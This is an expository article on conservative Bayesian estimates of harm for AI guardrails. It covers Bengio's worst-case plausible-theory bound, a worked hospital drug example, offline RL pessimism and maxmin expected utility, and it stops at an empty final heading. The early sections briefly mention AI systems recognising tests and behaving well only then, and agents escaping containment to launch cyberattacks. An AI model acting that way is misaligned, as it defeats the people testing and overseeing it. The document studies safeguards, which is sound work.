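# Conservative estimates of the probability of harm when the true world model is unknown

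## Theories, posteriors and the probability of harm

A conservative estimate of the probability of harm should be no lower than the true chance that an action ends badly, even though that chance is unknown. Such an estimate is needed when several theories of the world fit the same evidence but predict different chances of harm from the action. A familiar approach is to average the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the better supported theories. A more cautious approach is to set aside the theories that the evidence has made implausible and take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Both approaches use Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty about theories as probabilities. Recent interest in the cautious approach comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where a program has to allow or block an action that an AI system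 is about to take.

### Why judge each action separately

Developers mostly find out whether an AI system is dangerous by testing it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post of August 2024, calls such tests spot checks. A test that finds bad behaviour is much more informative than one that finds none, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test, attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well during it. Running more tests does not solve this, since nobody can try every possible pair of query and output. Bengio's alternative is to assess the risk case by case at run time, when the system is about to answer or act. Whether one action is too risky in one situation is a far smaller question than whether the system is safe in general. It has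 also become a pressing question. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 2026, Bengio points to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks that nobody had specified as a goal.

Bengio described the idea behind the method in February 2024, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He argued that an AI system that kept track of every theory still plausible given the data could act safely by refusing any action for which even one of those theories predicts major harm. The correct theory is among the plausible ones, so if it predicts major harm, the system will refuse the action.

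Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published a revised version at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They want an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, built only from quantities that a machine-learning system could in principle estimate from data. They do not claim to have a working safeguard. The theorems assume that the Bayesian calculations are exact, and they require some process that supplies information about harm, which they leave to future work.

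The paper is part of a larger programme to build a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this system generate theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities derived from those theories. One intended use is to estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and to block the action when that chance is too high. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is building such a system and has secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

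### How evidence reweights theories

In this literature, a theory, or world model, is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how observations and harm come about. It assigns a probability to everything that could be observed, and a probability of harm to every action under consideration. The usual symbol for a theory is $\tau$, and $\tau^*$ is the true theory, which generates the data.

Even a large amount of data may not always single out the true theory. Bengio's February 2024 post gives a reason from the study of causation. A theory on which X causes Y and a theory on which Y causes X can give identical probabilities to everything that anyone passively observes about X and Y, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes to change X. An action is such an intervention, so two theories can fit all past observations equally well and still give different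 probabilities that an action will cause harm.

Each theory starts with a *prior*, its weight before the data come in. The programme sets priors using a version of Occam's razor in which a theory that takes $L$ bits to write down gets a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$. Ten extra bits therefore divide its weight by $2^{10} = 1024$. The number of bits depends on the language used to write the theories, and Bengio and colleagues concede in their Scientist AI proposal that the choice of language remains an open question.

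The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability that it gave to the data that did in fact arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, the weight of the theory once the data $D$ are in:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}.$$

In a hypothetical case, an AI system on a hospital ward proposes giving a patient a drug, and three theories could explain the patient's symptoms. On theory A, the patient has a common infection. On theory B, the patient has a different, temporary disorder. On theory T, the patient has a rare condition in which the drug is dangerous. The priors for A, B and T are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. A blood test then comes back positive. The probability of this result is 0.6 under A and 0.1 under both B and T.

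The products of prior and likelihood are

- for A, $0.60 \times 0.6 = 0.36$
- for B, $0.38 \times 0.1 = 0.038$
- for T, $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$

and they sum to 0.4, which was the overall probability of a positive test before anyone saw the result. Dividing each product by 0.4 gives posteriors of 0.90, 0.095 and 0.005.

The test has cut T's weight to a quarter of what it was, but B is still 19 times as probable as T because the result was equally probable under both theories. If every possible result of this test is equally probable under both, repeating it will not change the ratio. Only an observation that is more probable under one theory than the other can do that. The posterior from each update serves as the prior for the next, and if the observations are independent, their order does not affect the final weights.

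Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the theories under consideration. If the true theory is missing or has a prior of zero, no evidence can give it a positive posterior. The assumption that the true theory is included with a positive prior is called realizability.

### Chance within a theory, uncertainty between theories

Each of the three theories also gives a probability that the drug will cause a severe reaction.

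| Theory | Prior | Probability of the positive test | Posterior | Probability of harm from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common infection | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B, passing disorder | 0.38 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| T, rare condition | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.9 |

The posterior of A and the probability of harm under T are both nine tenths, so they are easy to confuse. The first is a degree of confidence in a diagnosis, and the second is the chance that a patient who has the rare condition will react severely to the drug. One in ten such patients would take it and come to no harm. A better diagnostic test would change the first number but not the second, which is calculated assuming that the patient has the condition.

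A simpler pair of cases shows why the difference matters. In one, the doctors know which illness the patient has, and the drug harms half of all people with that illness. In the other, the patient has one of two illnesses with equal probability, and the drug always harms people with one of them and never harms people with the other. The overall probability of harm is 0.5 in both cases. But in the second case, the doctors could test for the illness and then know for certain whether the drug is safe for the patient. In the first, they already know the illness, and within the theory there is nothing else they could learn that would help them predict whether the drug will harm the patient.

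The overall figure of 0.5 is a *posterior average*, also called the posterior predictive. It weights the prediction of each theory by the posterior of that theory:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

Here $H=1$ means that harm occurs, and $x$ is the context, which includes both the situation and the action under consideration. The formula applies the law of total probability. It represents the two kinds of uncertainty as separate factors inside the sum, but they can no longer be distinguished once the terms are added up. If an AI system gives probabilities directly, without listing any theories, its answers may not satisfy this law. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether language models' answers do when the prompt never states the explanation and the model has to infer it from evidence.

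Even a perfectly calculated posterior average describes what the evidence supports, which may differ from the true probability of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the latest formal account of the Scientist AI, distinguishes the posterior from the unknown distribution that generates the data, and offers its safety guarantee relative to the posterior only. In the hospital case, if A, B and T are the only candidates, the true probability of harm is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.9. With the posteriors in the table, the average falls between 0.002 and 0.9, so it equals none of the three.

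### What counts as harm

The theory treats harm as a yes-or-no event $H$. The mathematics places no other condition on $H$, so the results are general, but anyone applying them must decide what counts as harm. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether to define it causally or counterfactually. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out both accounts. On the causal account, a decision harms a person if it is a cause of the harm she suffers; on the counterfactual account, it harms her if she would have been better off without it. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that causes a bad reaction, and a second doctor would otherwise have given her the same drug an hour later. The first doctor's decision caused the reaction, but the patient would have been no better off without it. The two accounts give different values of $H$ for the same events, so the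 same theory could yield two different harm probabilities.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of $H$ as a normative decision for people to make and do not try to resolve it. They propose writing the specification in natural language and having the posterior cover its possible readings. Each theory then includes a reading of "harm" as well as an account of the patient, and a theory whose reading makes the action harmful is treated like any other.

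The objects are easiest to picture in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step in an environment whose state it can see. Bengio and colleagues use one as an illustration in the oracle paper. An observation is a transition $(s, a, s', r)$, meaning that the agent was in state $s$, took action $a$, arrived in state $s'$ and received reward $r$. On the ward, $s$ might be the patient's chart, $a$ the drug, $s'$ the chart next morning and $r$ a score for recovery. The context is the pair $x = (s, a)$. A theory gives the probability of each next state and reward. It also covers how past actions were chosen, since the data depend on that too. The data may be one continuous record in which each step depends on the last. One could instead get independent observations by running a fixed policy many times and drawing transitions at random from the runs.

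Write $h(s')$ for the probability that state $s'$ counts as harmful. To get the harm probability under a theory, average $h$ over the possible next states, giving each state the weight that the theory gives it:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D) = \sum_{s'} h(s')\,P_\tau(s' \mid x).$$

In the simplest case, the chart records harm. Then $h$ is 1 for a state with a severe reaction and 0 for any other, and every recorded reaction updates the posterior over theories. In other cases nobody records harm, and another procedure, perhaps a language model that encodes human preferences, must estimate the probability that $s'$ is harmful. Suppose theory A assigns probability 0.01 to a rash after the drug, the procedure assigns probability 0.1 to a rash counting as a severe reaction, and all other outcomes are harmless. Then A's harm probability is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, as in the table.

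Under the second arrangement, if every theory relies on the same procedure, its mistakes affect every theory's probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may be unreliable. The data contain no observations of harm, so they cannot correct these mistakes. Consulting more theories helps only if they use different interpretations of "harm".

### Guardrails and the open question

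A *guardrail* is a procedure that accepts or refuses a proposed action, given its context. The guardrails discussed here estimate the probability of harm and refuse the action when the estimate exceeds a *rejection threshold* $C$. People have to choose $C$ based on how much risk they will tolerate, because it can't be derived mathematically.

Refusing to answer is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. The guardrail in the 2026 paper withholds an answer when releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. This analysis assumes that withholding is the conservative option. According to the paper, cases where withholding itself carries risk need separate treatment. Such cases are common in medicine, so the example assumes that the patient is stable and can wait for another test.

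If the limit $C$ is 0.01, the drug's probability of harm is well within it under A and B, which together hold 99.5 per cent of the posterior. Under T, the probability of harm is 90 times the limit. Should the guardrail let the system give the drug?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A vote on whether an action is harmful comes out right only if that member is in the majority. In the ward example, the theories also have unequal weights, and T has only half of one per cent. Averaging the three predictions puts the drug under the threshold, while taking the highest puts it far over.

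## Averaging over theories or taking the worst plausible one

For the drug on the ward, the posterior average is

$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.095 \times 0.002 + 0.005 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0056.$$

The average of 0.0056 is below the rejection threshold of 0.01, so a guardrail that averages would allow the drug. Theory T contributes 0.0045 of that average, about four fifths, although it has only 0.5% of the posterior probability. T predicts a 0.9 probability of harm, but its small weight divides this by 200, which brings it below the threshold.

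The worst-case estimate is the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible:

$$\max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

The plausibility threshold, written $\alpha$, determines which theories those are. If T is plausible, the estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the drug. If T is not plausible, the estimate is B's 0.002 and the guardrail allows it. The worst-case estimate is then lower than the average, and therefore less cautious, because theories outside the plausible set don't affect it.

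In the committee story, Bengio and colleagues suggest using the highest probability of harm that any member predicts. The member with the correct theory cannot have predicted more than that, so the true probability cannot be higher. An average does not guarantee this. Suppose 99 of the committee's 100 members put the probability of harm at 0.001 and one puts it at 0.9. The average is 0.00999, just under the threshold, so the committee approves the action. If the lone member is right, the action will probably do harm, even though no one miscalculated.

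### The case for the average

Suppose a severe reaction is a loss of 100 units, on whatever scale the hospital uses, and withholding the drug for a day is a loss of 1. Under any one theory, the expected loss from giving the drug is 100 times that theory's probability of harm. Averaging over the posterior gives 100 times the posterior average, or 0.56, which is less than the loss of 1 from withholding the drug. In general, if harm is a loss of $L$ and refusing is a loss of $b$, acting has the lower expected loss exactly when the posterior average is below $b/L$. That ratio is one way to choose the rejection threshold $C$, and here it equals 0.01. Expected loss depends on the theories only through the posterior average, so a doctor who trusts the posterior and wants to minimise expected loss needs no other summary of how the theories disagree.

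The average is also calibrated if cases arise with the frequencies in the prior. Among 100,000 patients with the three illnesses in those proportions, about 40,000 will test positive. If all of them take the drug, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Illness | Patients with a positive test | Severe reactions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36,000 | 36 |
| B | 3,800 | 7.6 |
| T | 200 | 180 |
| All | 40,000 | 223.6 |

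The rate of reactions is 223.6 in 40,000, or 0.0056, which matches the averaged estimate. Giving everyone the drug leads to a total loss of 22,360 units, compared with 40,000 for withholding it from everyone. But for the 200 patients with the rare condition, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 160.

Statisticians draw the same distinction elsewhere. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) gives a result on how much a Bayesian estimate improves. The paper cautions that, if the model is correctly specified, the result holds on average over truths drawn from the prior, but may not hold for one fixed truth.

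How much this matters depends on what the theories are about. A hospital can check a prior about its patients against its records. But when the theories describe how the world works, only one of them is true, and there are no records of how often worlds like T come up. The prior is then a judgement, such as a preference for theories with short descriptions, and the decision can depend on it. If the prior of T had been 0.04 instead of 0.02, with B reduced to 0.36, T's posterior after the same test result would have been 0.01. The average would have been 0.0101, and the guardrail would have blocked the drug.

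### A bound on the truth from the average

The average does imply something about the true theory, whatever the prior. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as the true theory's own term:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, D) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D).$$

Dividing by the posterior of the true theory gives

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \frac{P(H=1 \mid x, D)}{P(\tau^* \mid D)}.$$

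This holds for any data, as long as the true theory has a positive posterior. If A is true, the bound is $0.00559/0.90 \approx 0.0062$, which is below the threshold. If B is true, the bound is 0.059, almost 30 times the actual probability. If T is true, which is the only case where the drug is dangerous, the bound is $0.00559/0.005 \approx 1.12$, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

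A guardrail can't use the inequality directly because the true theory is unknown, and so is the posterior to divide by. It would need a known lower bound $w$ on the true theory's posterior, and could then bound the probability of harm by the average divided by $w$. But given such a $w$, it could instead take the highest prediction among all theories with a posterior of at least $w$. This maximum is a valid bound because the true theory is one of them. It is also at least as tight, because by the same inequality none of these theories can predict a probability above the average divided by $w$.

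The two bounds can differ greatly. If $w$ is 0.05, only A and B qualify, so the maximum is 0.002, while dividing the average by $w$ gives 0.11. If $w$ is 0.005, T also qualifies, and the bounds rise to 0.9 and 1.12. Bengio and colleagues note that a weaker bound of their own, which also divides by a small number, can be far above 1. They consider the maximum over plausible theories much stronger, though harder to compute.

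### The case for the worst case

If the true theory is in the plausible set, the worst-case estimate is at least as high as the true theory's prediction, because it is the highest prediction in the set. This holds however the posterior divides its weight among the theories. Someone who doubts that T deserves a weight of exactly half of one per cent, but agrees that it shouldn't be ruled out, can therefore rely on the bound.

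However, the estimate is usually far too high. For a patient with the common infection, 0.9 is 900 times the true probability. On the ward, refusing the drug to all 40,000 patients prevents about 224 reactions, but by the hospital's own costs, that is not worth doing.

The case changes if the theories are about the drug instead of the patient. Suppose all 40,000 patients get the drug from one batch, and T is now the theory that the batch is contaminated. With the same posteriors and harm probabilities, the average is still 0.0056, but the risks no longer balance out across patients with different illnesses. Depending on which theory is true, about one in a thousand patients will react, or one in five hundred, or nine in ten. If T is true, giving the whole batch causes about 36,000 reactions.

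In practice the hospital would notice long before that. A single severe reaction raises the posterior probability of T from 0.005 to 0.0045/0.00559, or about 0.80, and a guardrail that averages then blocks the next dose. Such a guardrail can therefore correct itself after a mistake, provided that someone observes the harm and the first instance is bearable. It can't do so if nobody records the harm or if the first instance ends everything at once, so a bound that holds before the first mistake is most useful for those harms.

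The bound still depends on the prior, because the prior partly determines which theories are plausible. The estimate for the drug jumps from 0.002 to 0.9 when T enters the plausible set.

The two estimates rest on different assumptions. To minimise expected cost with the average, the decision maker has to accept all the prior weights and compute the posterior correctly. For the average to be calibrated, cases must also occur with the frequencies in the prior. The worst-case bound requires the true theory to be among those considered (realizability) and to stay in the plausible set as data come in. Bengio and colleagues' theorems give conditions under which it stays there, either eventually or with a chosen probability. Both estimates assume that each theory's own probability of harm is calculated correctly.

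### Rules in between

A posterior quantile is one compromise. It is found by ranking the theories from least to most predicted harm and adding up their posteriors in that order until the total reaches a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. The estimate is the prediction of the last theory added. For the drug, A brings the total to 90 per cent and B to 99.5 per cent, so the 95 per cent quantile is 0.002. It would still be 0.002 if T predicted certain harm, because the quantile does not depend on how much harm the remaining theories predict.

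Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does register this. It is the mean prediction over the worst fraction $\beta$ of the posterior. For $\beta = 0.05$, the worst 5 per cent consists of all of T's 0.005 and 0.045 of B's weight:

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.045 \times 0.002}{0.05} \approx 0.092.$$

This is nine times the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the drug. With $\beta = 1$, CVaR is the posterior average, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero it becomes the highest prediction of any theory with positive weight. For this drug, CVaR is above 0.01 when $\beta$ is below about 0.51.

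| Rule | Estimate for the drug | Decision at $C = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0056 | allow |
| 95 per cent quantile | 0.002 | allow |
| 99.9 per cent quantile | 0.9 | refuse |
| CVaR, worst 5 per cent | 0.092 | refuse |
| CVaR, worst 1 per cent | 0.451 | refuse |
| Highest plausible, T excluded | 0.002 | allow |
| Highest plausible, T included | 0.9 | refuse |

Both compromises are valid upper bounds if the true theory has a posterior above $\beta$ (taking the quantile at level $1-\beta$). The theories that predict at least as much harm as the true one then hold more than $\beta$ of the posterior, so the worst $\beta$ contains only such theories. T's posterior is far below 0.05, so neither 0.002 nor 0.092 is an upper bound on the 0.9 probability of harm that T predicts.

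Quantiles have an advantage over judging theories one at a time, because they reflect the combined posterior of similar theories. Suppose that 100 slightly different theories each have a posterior of 0.001 and predict harm with probability 0.9, while all other theories predict lower probabilities. A rule that considers only theories with a posterior of at least 0.005 would exclude all 100. Together they hold a tenth of the posterior, so the 95 per cent quantile is 0.9.

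### Pessimism when learning from fixed data

Researchers have compared pessimism with averaging in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed record of past actions and their results, without trying out actions as it learns. The aim is a high return, which is the total reward over time. Many models of the environment fit the record but disagree about actions that rarely appear in it, so the program needs a way to evaluate those actions.

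Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the two approaches side by side. With $J(\pi, m)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, the pessimistic and Bayesian objectives are

$$\max_\pi \min_{m\ \text{plausible}} J(\pi, m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \sum_m P(m \mid D)\,J(\pi, m).$$

In pessimistic methods, a low return takes the place of harm. In practice, many of these methods subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the learned models disagree, rather than searching for the worst model. Others train models adversarially to predict low returns.

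In theory, pessimism has a clear advantage when data are limited. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), earlier guarantees require data that cover every policy under consideration. A pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover the others badly. The drawback, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the learned policy avoids actions with little data, even those that would have been very good.

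Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a two-armed slot machine. All the data come from one arm, which pays out half the time. A program with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always pulls that arm. The Bayesian program tries the unknown arm briefly and then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if that arm is better. The program corrects itself like the hospital that stops after one reaction, and this works because a bad pull loses only a little reward.

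They then built Neubay, a Bayesian method that trains 100 models and does not penalize uncertainty, and ran it on 33 datasets. Most involve simulated bodies learning to move. The Adroit tasks involve a robotic arm, and the AntMaze tasks involve a four-legged robot in a maze. The scores below are averages, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Neubay | Best pessimistic method with learned models |
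|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Pessimism is ahead on all four averages. Neubay has the best mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains are statistically significant. These results only partly match the slot machine example. Neubay is among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of the 7 with middling behaviour and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with middling behaviour and narrow coverage.

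These methods differ in more than their pessimism, so a fairer test is to add a penalty to Neubay and change nothing else. On D4RL locomotion, a moderate penalty changes the average score from 80.1 to 80.4, and the heaviest lowers it to 57.4. On NeoRL, every penalty that Ni and colleagues tried lowers the average. But a penalty raises the score on one dataset, hopper-medium, from 54.2 to 105.8, and the best penalty size varies by task. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version.

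*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for dropping pessimism. Its method, PSPO, draws models at random from a posterior. PSPO has an average score of 91.2 over 18 D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest pessimistic alternative. The reported p-value of about 0.029 matches a one-sided test with 18 datasets and the paper's test statistic of 2.019. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. PSPO is also still somewhat cautious, because it penalises policies that stray from the behaviour in the data. Without this penalty, its scores fall by between 5 and 79 per cent, depending on the dataset.

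Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) keep the pessimism but make it adjustable in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. They start from a quantile rule that ranks $N$ learned models by predicted return and uses the $k$-th lowest, which is the worst case when $k = 1$. Their method, PhyB, instead takes a weighted mean over the $k$ lowest, with more weight on the lower ones, so it is similar to CVaR. They prove that the estimated return never falls as $k$ grows, and that for a fixed $k$ its expected value never rises as $N$ grows. The second result implies that any worst-case rule becomes more pessimistic as it consults more models, even if the evidence stays the same.

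The dispute now concerns what happens after training. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that pessimism suits a policy that stays fixed after training. If the policy will keep learning in use, an action that training has nearly eliminated may be hard to recover, even when new evidence would show it to be good. They add that an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse.

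These results matter less for a guardrail than the scores suggest. The benchmarks measure average return, and a method can do well on that measure even if its estimates are too optimistic. PSPO's models, for example, consistently predict higher returns than PSPO achieves. Ni and colleagues also chose Neubay's settings by running the trained policies in the real test environment. This is common in the field, but it would be unsafe if a bad policy could cause serious harm. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest considering restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

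Bengio and colleagues compare the two estimates as guardrails in a simulation where an agent chooses among ten arms of a slot machine. The harm is an explosion, which occurs if a reward exceeds a set level and ends the episode. The guardrail that averages prevents all explosions when $C$ is small but allows many when $C$ is larger. With plausibility thresholds in the middle of the range, the worst-case guardrail performs much like the averaging one, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions and sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The worst-case guardrail can allow more explosions for the same reason as in the ward example. Once the plausible set leaves out a theory like T, the maximum ignores the probability of harm under that theory, while the average still includes it.

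## Maxmin expected utility and aversion to ambiguity

A doctor who withholds the drug because of theory T gives T more influence than its posterior warrants. That looks like a mistake under expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this theory its best-known foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences between acts with uncertain results obey all his postulates behaves as if she gave each event a single probability and chose the act with the highest expected utility. The worst-case rule breaks one of these postulates, so it needs a different defence.

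### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays 100 dollars. The player chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

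| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Suppose the player gives the three colours probabilities $r$, $b$ and $y$. Preferring I to II means that $r > b$. Preferring IV to III means that $b + y > r + y$, so $b > r$. No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, whatever the size of the prize.

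These choices break Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that a choice between two acts not depend on the states in which both have the same result. Bets I and II both lose on yellow. Bets III and IV are the same as I and II respectively, except that both win on yellow. Under the principle, someone who prefers I to II should therefore prefer III to IV.

Ellsberg presented his examples to leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Others saw the conflict but kept their choices, and according to Ellsberg, Savage himself was one of them. Ellsberg acknowledged that this evidence was informal. But the preference did more than break ties, because many people still chose red over yellow when the urn had one fewer red ball.

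Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to both the probabilities and the quality of their information about them. He called a situation ambiguous when this information gives little confidence in any one estimate. Ambiguity can arise from scarce data, or from plentiful data that conflict or may not be relevant. For example, a situation would be ambiguous if two theories fit all the observations but made different predictions about an action.

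Someone who cared only about the worst possible outcome would be indifferent between all four bets, since any of them can lose. The last column of the table instead gives the probability of winning each bet when the proportion of black to yellow balls is the worst for that bet. Choosing the bet with the higher minimum probability leads to I and then IV, which are the usual choices. The worst-case guardrail likewise uses the worst-case probability of harm, not the worst possible outcome.

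Ellsberg did not recommend relying on the minimum alone, because that would ignore probability judgements for which there is evidence. His own rule scores an act by

$$\rho \times (\text{best estimate of expected utility}) + (1-\rho) \times (\text{minimum expected utility}),$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best estimate. With $\rho = 1/4$, equal estimates for the three colours and a prize worth 6 units, bets I to IV score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4. Applied to the drug, with T among the plausible theories, the same formula mixes the average of 0.0056 with the worst case of 0.9. The result exceeds the threshold of 0.01 unless $\rho$ is above about 0.995, so even a small doubt about the average is enough to block the drug.

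A defender of Savage can object that the rule counts the worst possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. Ellsberg imagines a conservative decision maker who replies that she would trust her best estimate if she were betting pennies, but that when the stakes are high she also wants to know how bad her expected result could be if the estimate is wrong. The rule favours acts whose expected results depend little on the probabilities she is unsure of. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason why this would leave her worse off in the long run, though he did not prove that it wouldn't.

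### Axioms for the worst case

Ellsberg proposed a rule without deriving it from axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, provided axioms for the pure worst-case rule, and published the final version in 1989. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. An equal mixture of two acts works like a coin toss after the state has come about, which decides which act's lottery the person gets. They assume the following about a person's preferences:

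- She can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
- If she prefers $f$ to $g$, she also prefers a mixture of $f$ with a constant act $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$, and vice versa. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. This is *certainty independence*.
- If she prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$, and another is worse.
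- If $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in every state, it is at least as good overall.
- If she is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either. This is *uncertainty aversion*.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions such that she weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ if and only if

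$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

The preferences determine $u$ up to the choice of zero and unit. They also determine the set $\mathcal{P}$, unless the person is indifferent between all acts. Under this rule, called maxmin expected utility, she chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over $\mathcal{P}$ is highest. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory of learning, builds on this rule.

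The urn shows why certainty independence restricts $h$ to constant acts. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have a minimum winning probability of zero, so the player is indifferent between them. An equal mixture of the two wins half the time if the ball is black or yellow. Since 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, the mixture wins with probability 1/3 whatever the proportion of each. The two bets hedge each other, so the player prefers the mixture to either.

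The ordinary independence axiom applies to mixtures with any act, so it rules out a preference for hedging. If the bets on black and yellow are equally good, the axiom says they should remain equally good after each is mixed with the bet on yellow. Mixing black with yellow gives the hedge, while mixing yellow with itself changes nothing, so the hedge can be no better than the bet on yellow. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with constant acts, because these can't hedge anything.

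The proof derives a set of probabilities from these axioms. On constant acts, certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the utility function. Every act is as good as some constant act. Let $I(a)$ be the utility of that constant act, where $a$ lists the utility of the original act in each state. Certainty independence implies that adding a constant to $a$ adds the same constant to $I(a)$, and that multiplying $a$ by a positive number multiplies $I(a)$ by the same number. Together with uncertainty aversion, it also implies that $I(a+b) \ge I(a) + I(b)$.

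A function with these properties is concave, so a separating hyperplane argument applies. For each list $b$, there is a probability distribution $P_b$ whose expected value for $b$ is $I(b)$ and whose expected value for any other list $a$ is at least $I(a)$. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the closure of the set of all these distributions and their mixtures, so the minimum expected value of $b$ over $\mathcal{P}$ is $I(b)$.

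The lotteries in this framework are convenient but not essential. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later derived maxmin expected utility for acts like Savage's, which lead directly to outcomes.

### The guardrail as a maxmin rule

The rule "refuse if any plausible theory gives harm a probability above $C$" belongs to this family. Let harm have utility $-1$, no harm 0, and refusing $-C$. Under theory $\tau$, the expected utility of acting is $-P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$, so its minimum over the plausible set is

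$$-\max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

Acting is at least as good as refusing when this is at least $-C$, that is, when the highest predicted probability of harm is at most $C$. The theorem requires a convex set, but the plausible set is a list of separate theories. Adding every mixture of those theories makes the set convex without changing the estimate, because a mixture never assigns harm a higher probability than the most pessimistic theory in it does.

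The match depends on refusal having the same known loss under every theory. Suppose instead that, on the scale where a severe reaction is a loss of 100, withholding the drug has an expected loss of 95 under B, because the passing disorder is dangerous untreated, and still has a loss of 1 under A and T. The worst expected loss is then 90 for giving the drug (under T) and 95 for withholding it (under B). A doctor who follows maxmin expected utility now gives the drug, while the guardrail would still refuse it.

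Ellsberg noticed a related bias in his own rule. The risks of familiar actions tend to be well known, while those of an innovation are ambiguous. The rule therefore favours current practice, sometimes even when that practice is dangerous. He added that confidence in the familiar risks may be mistaken. A guardrail that assigns a fixed loss to refusal has the same bias.

### Where the set comes from

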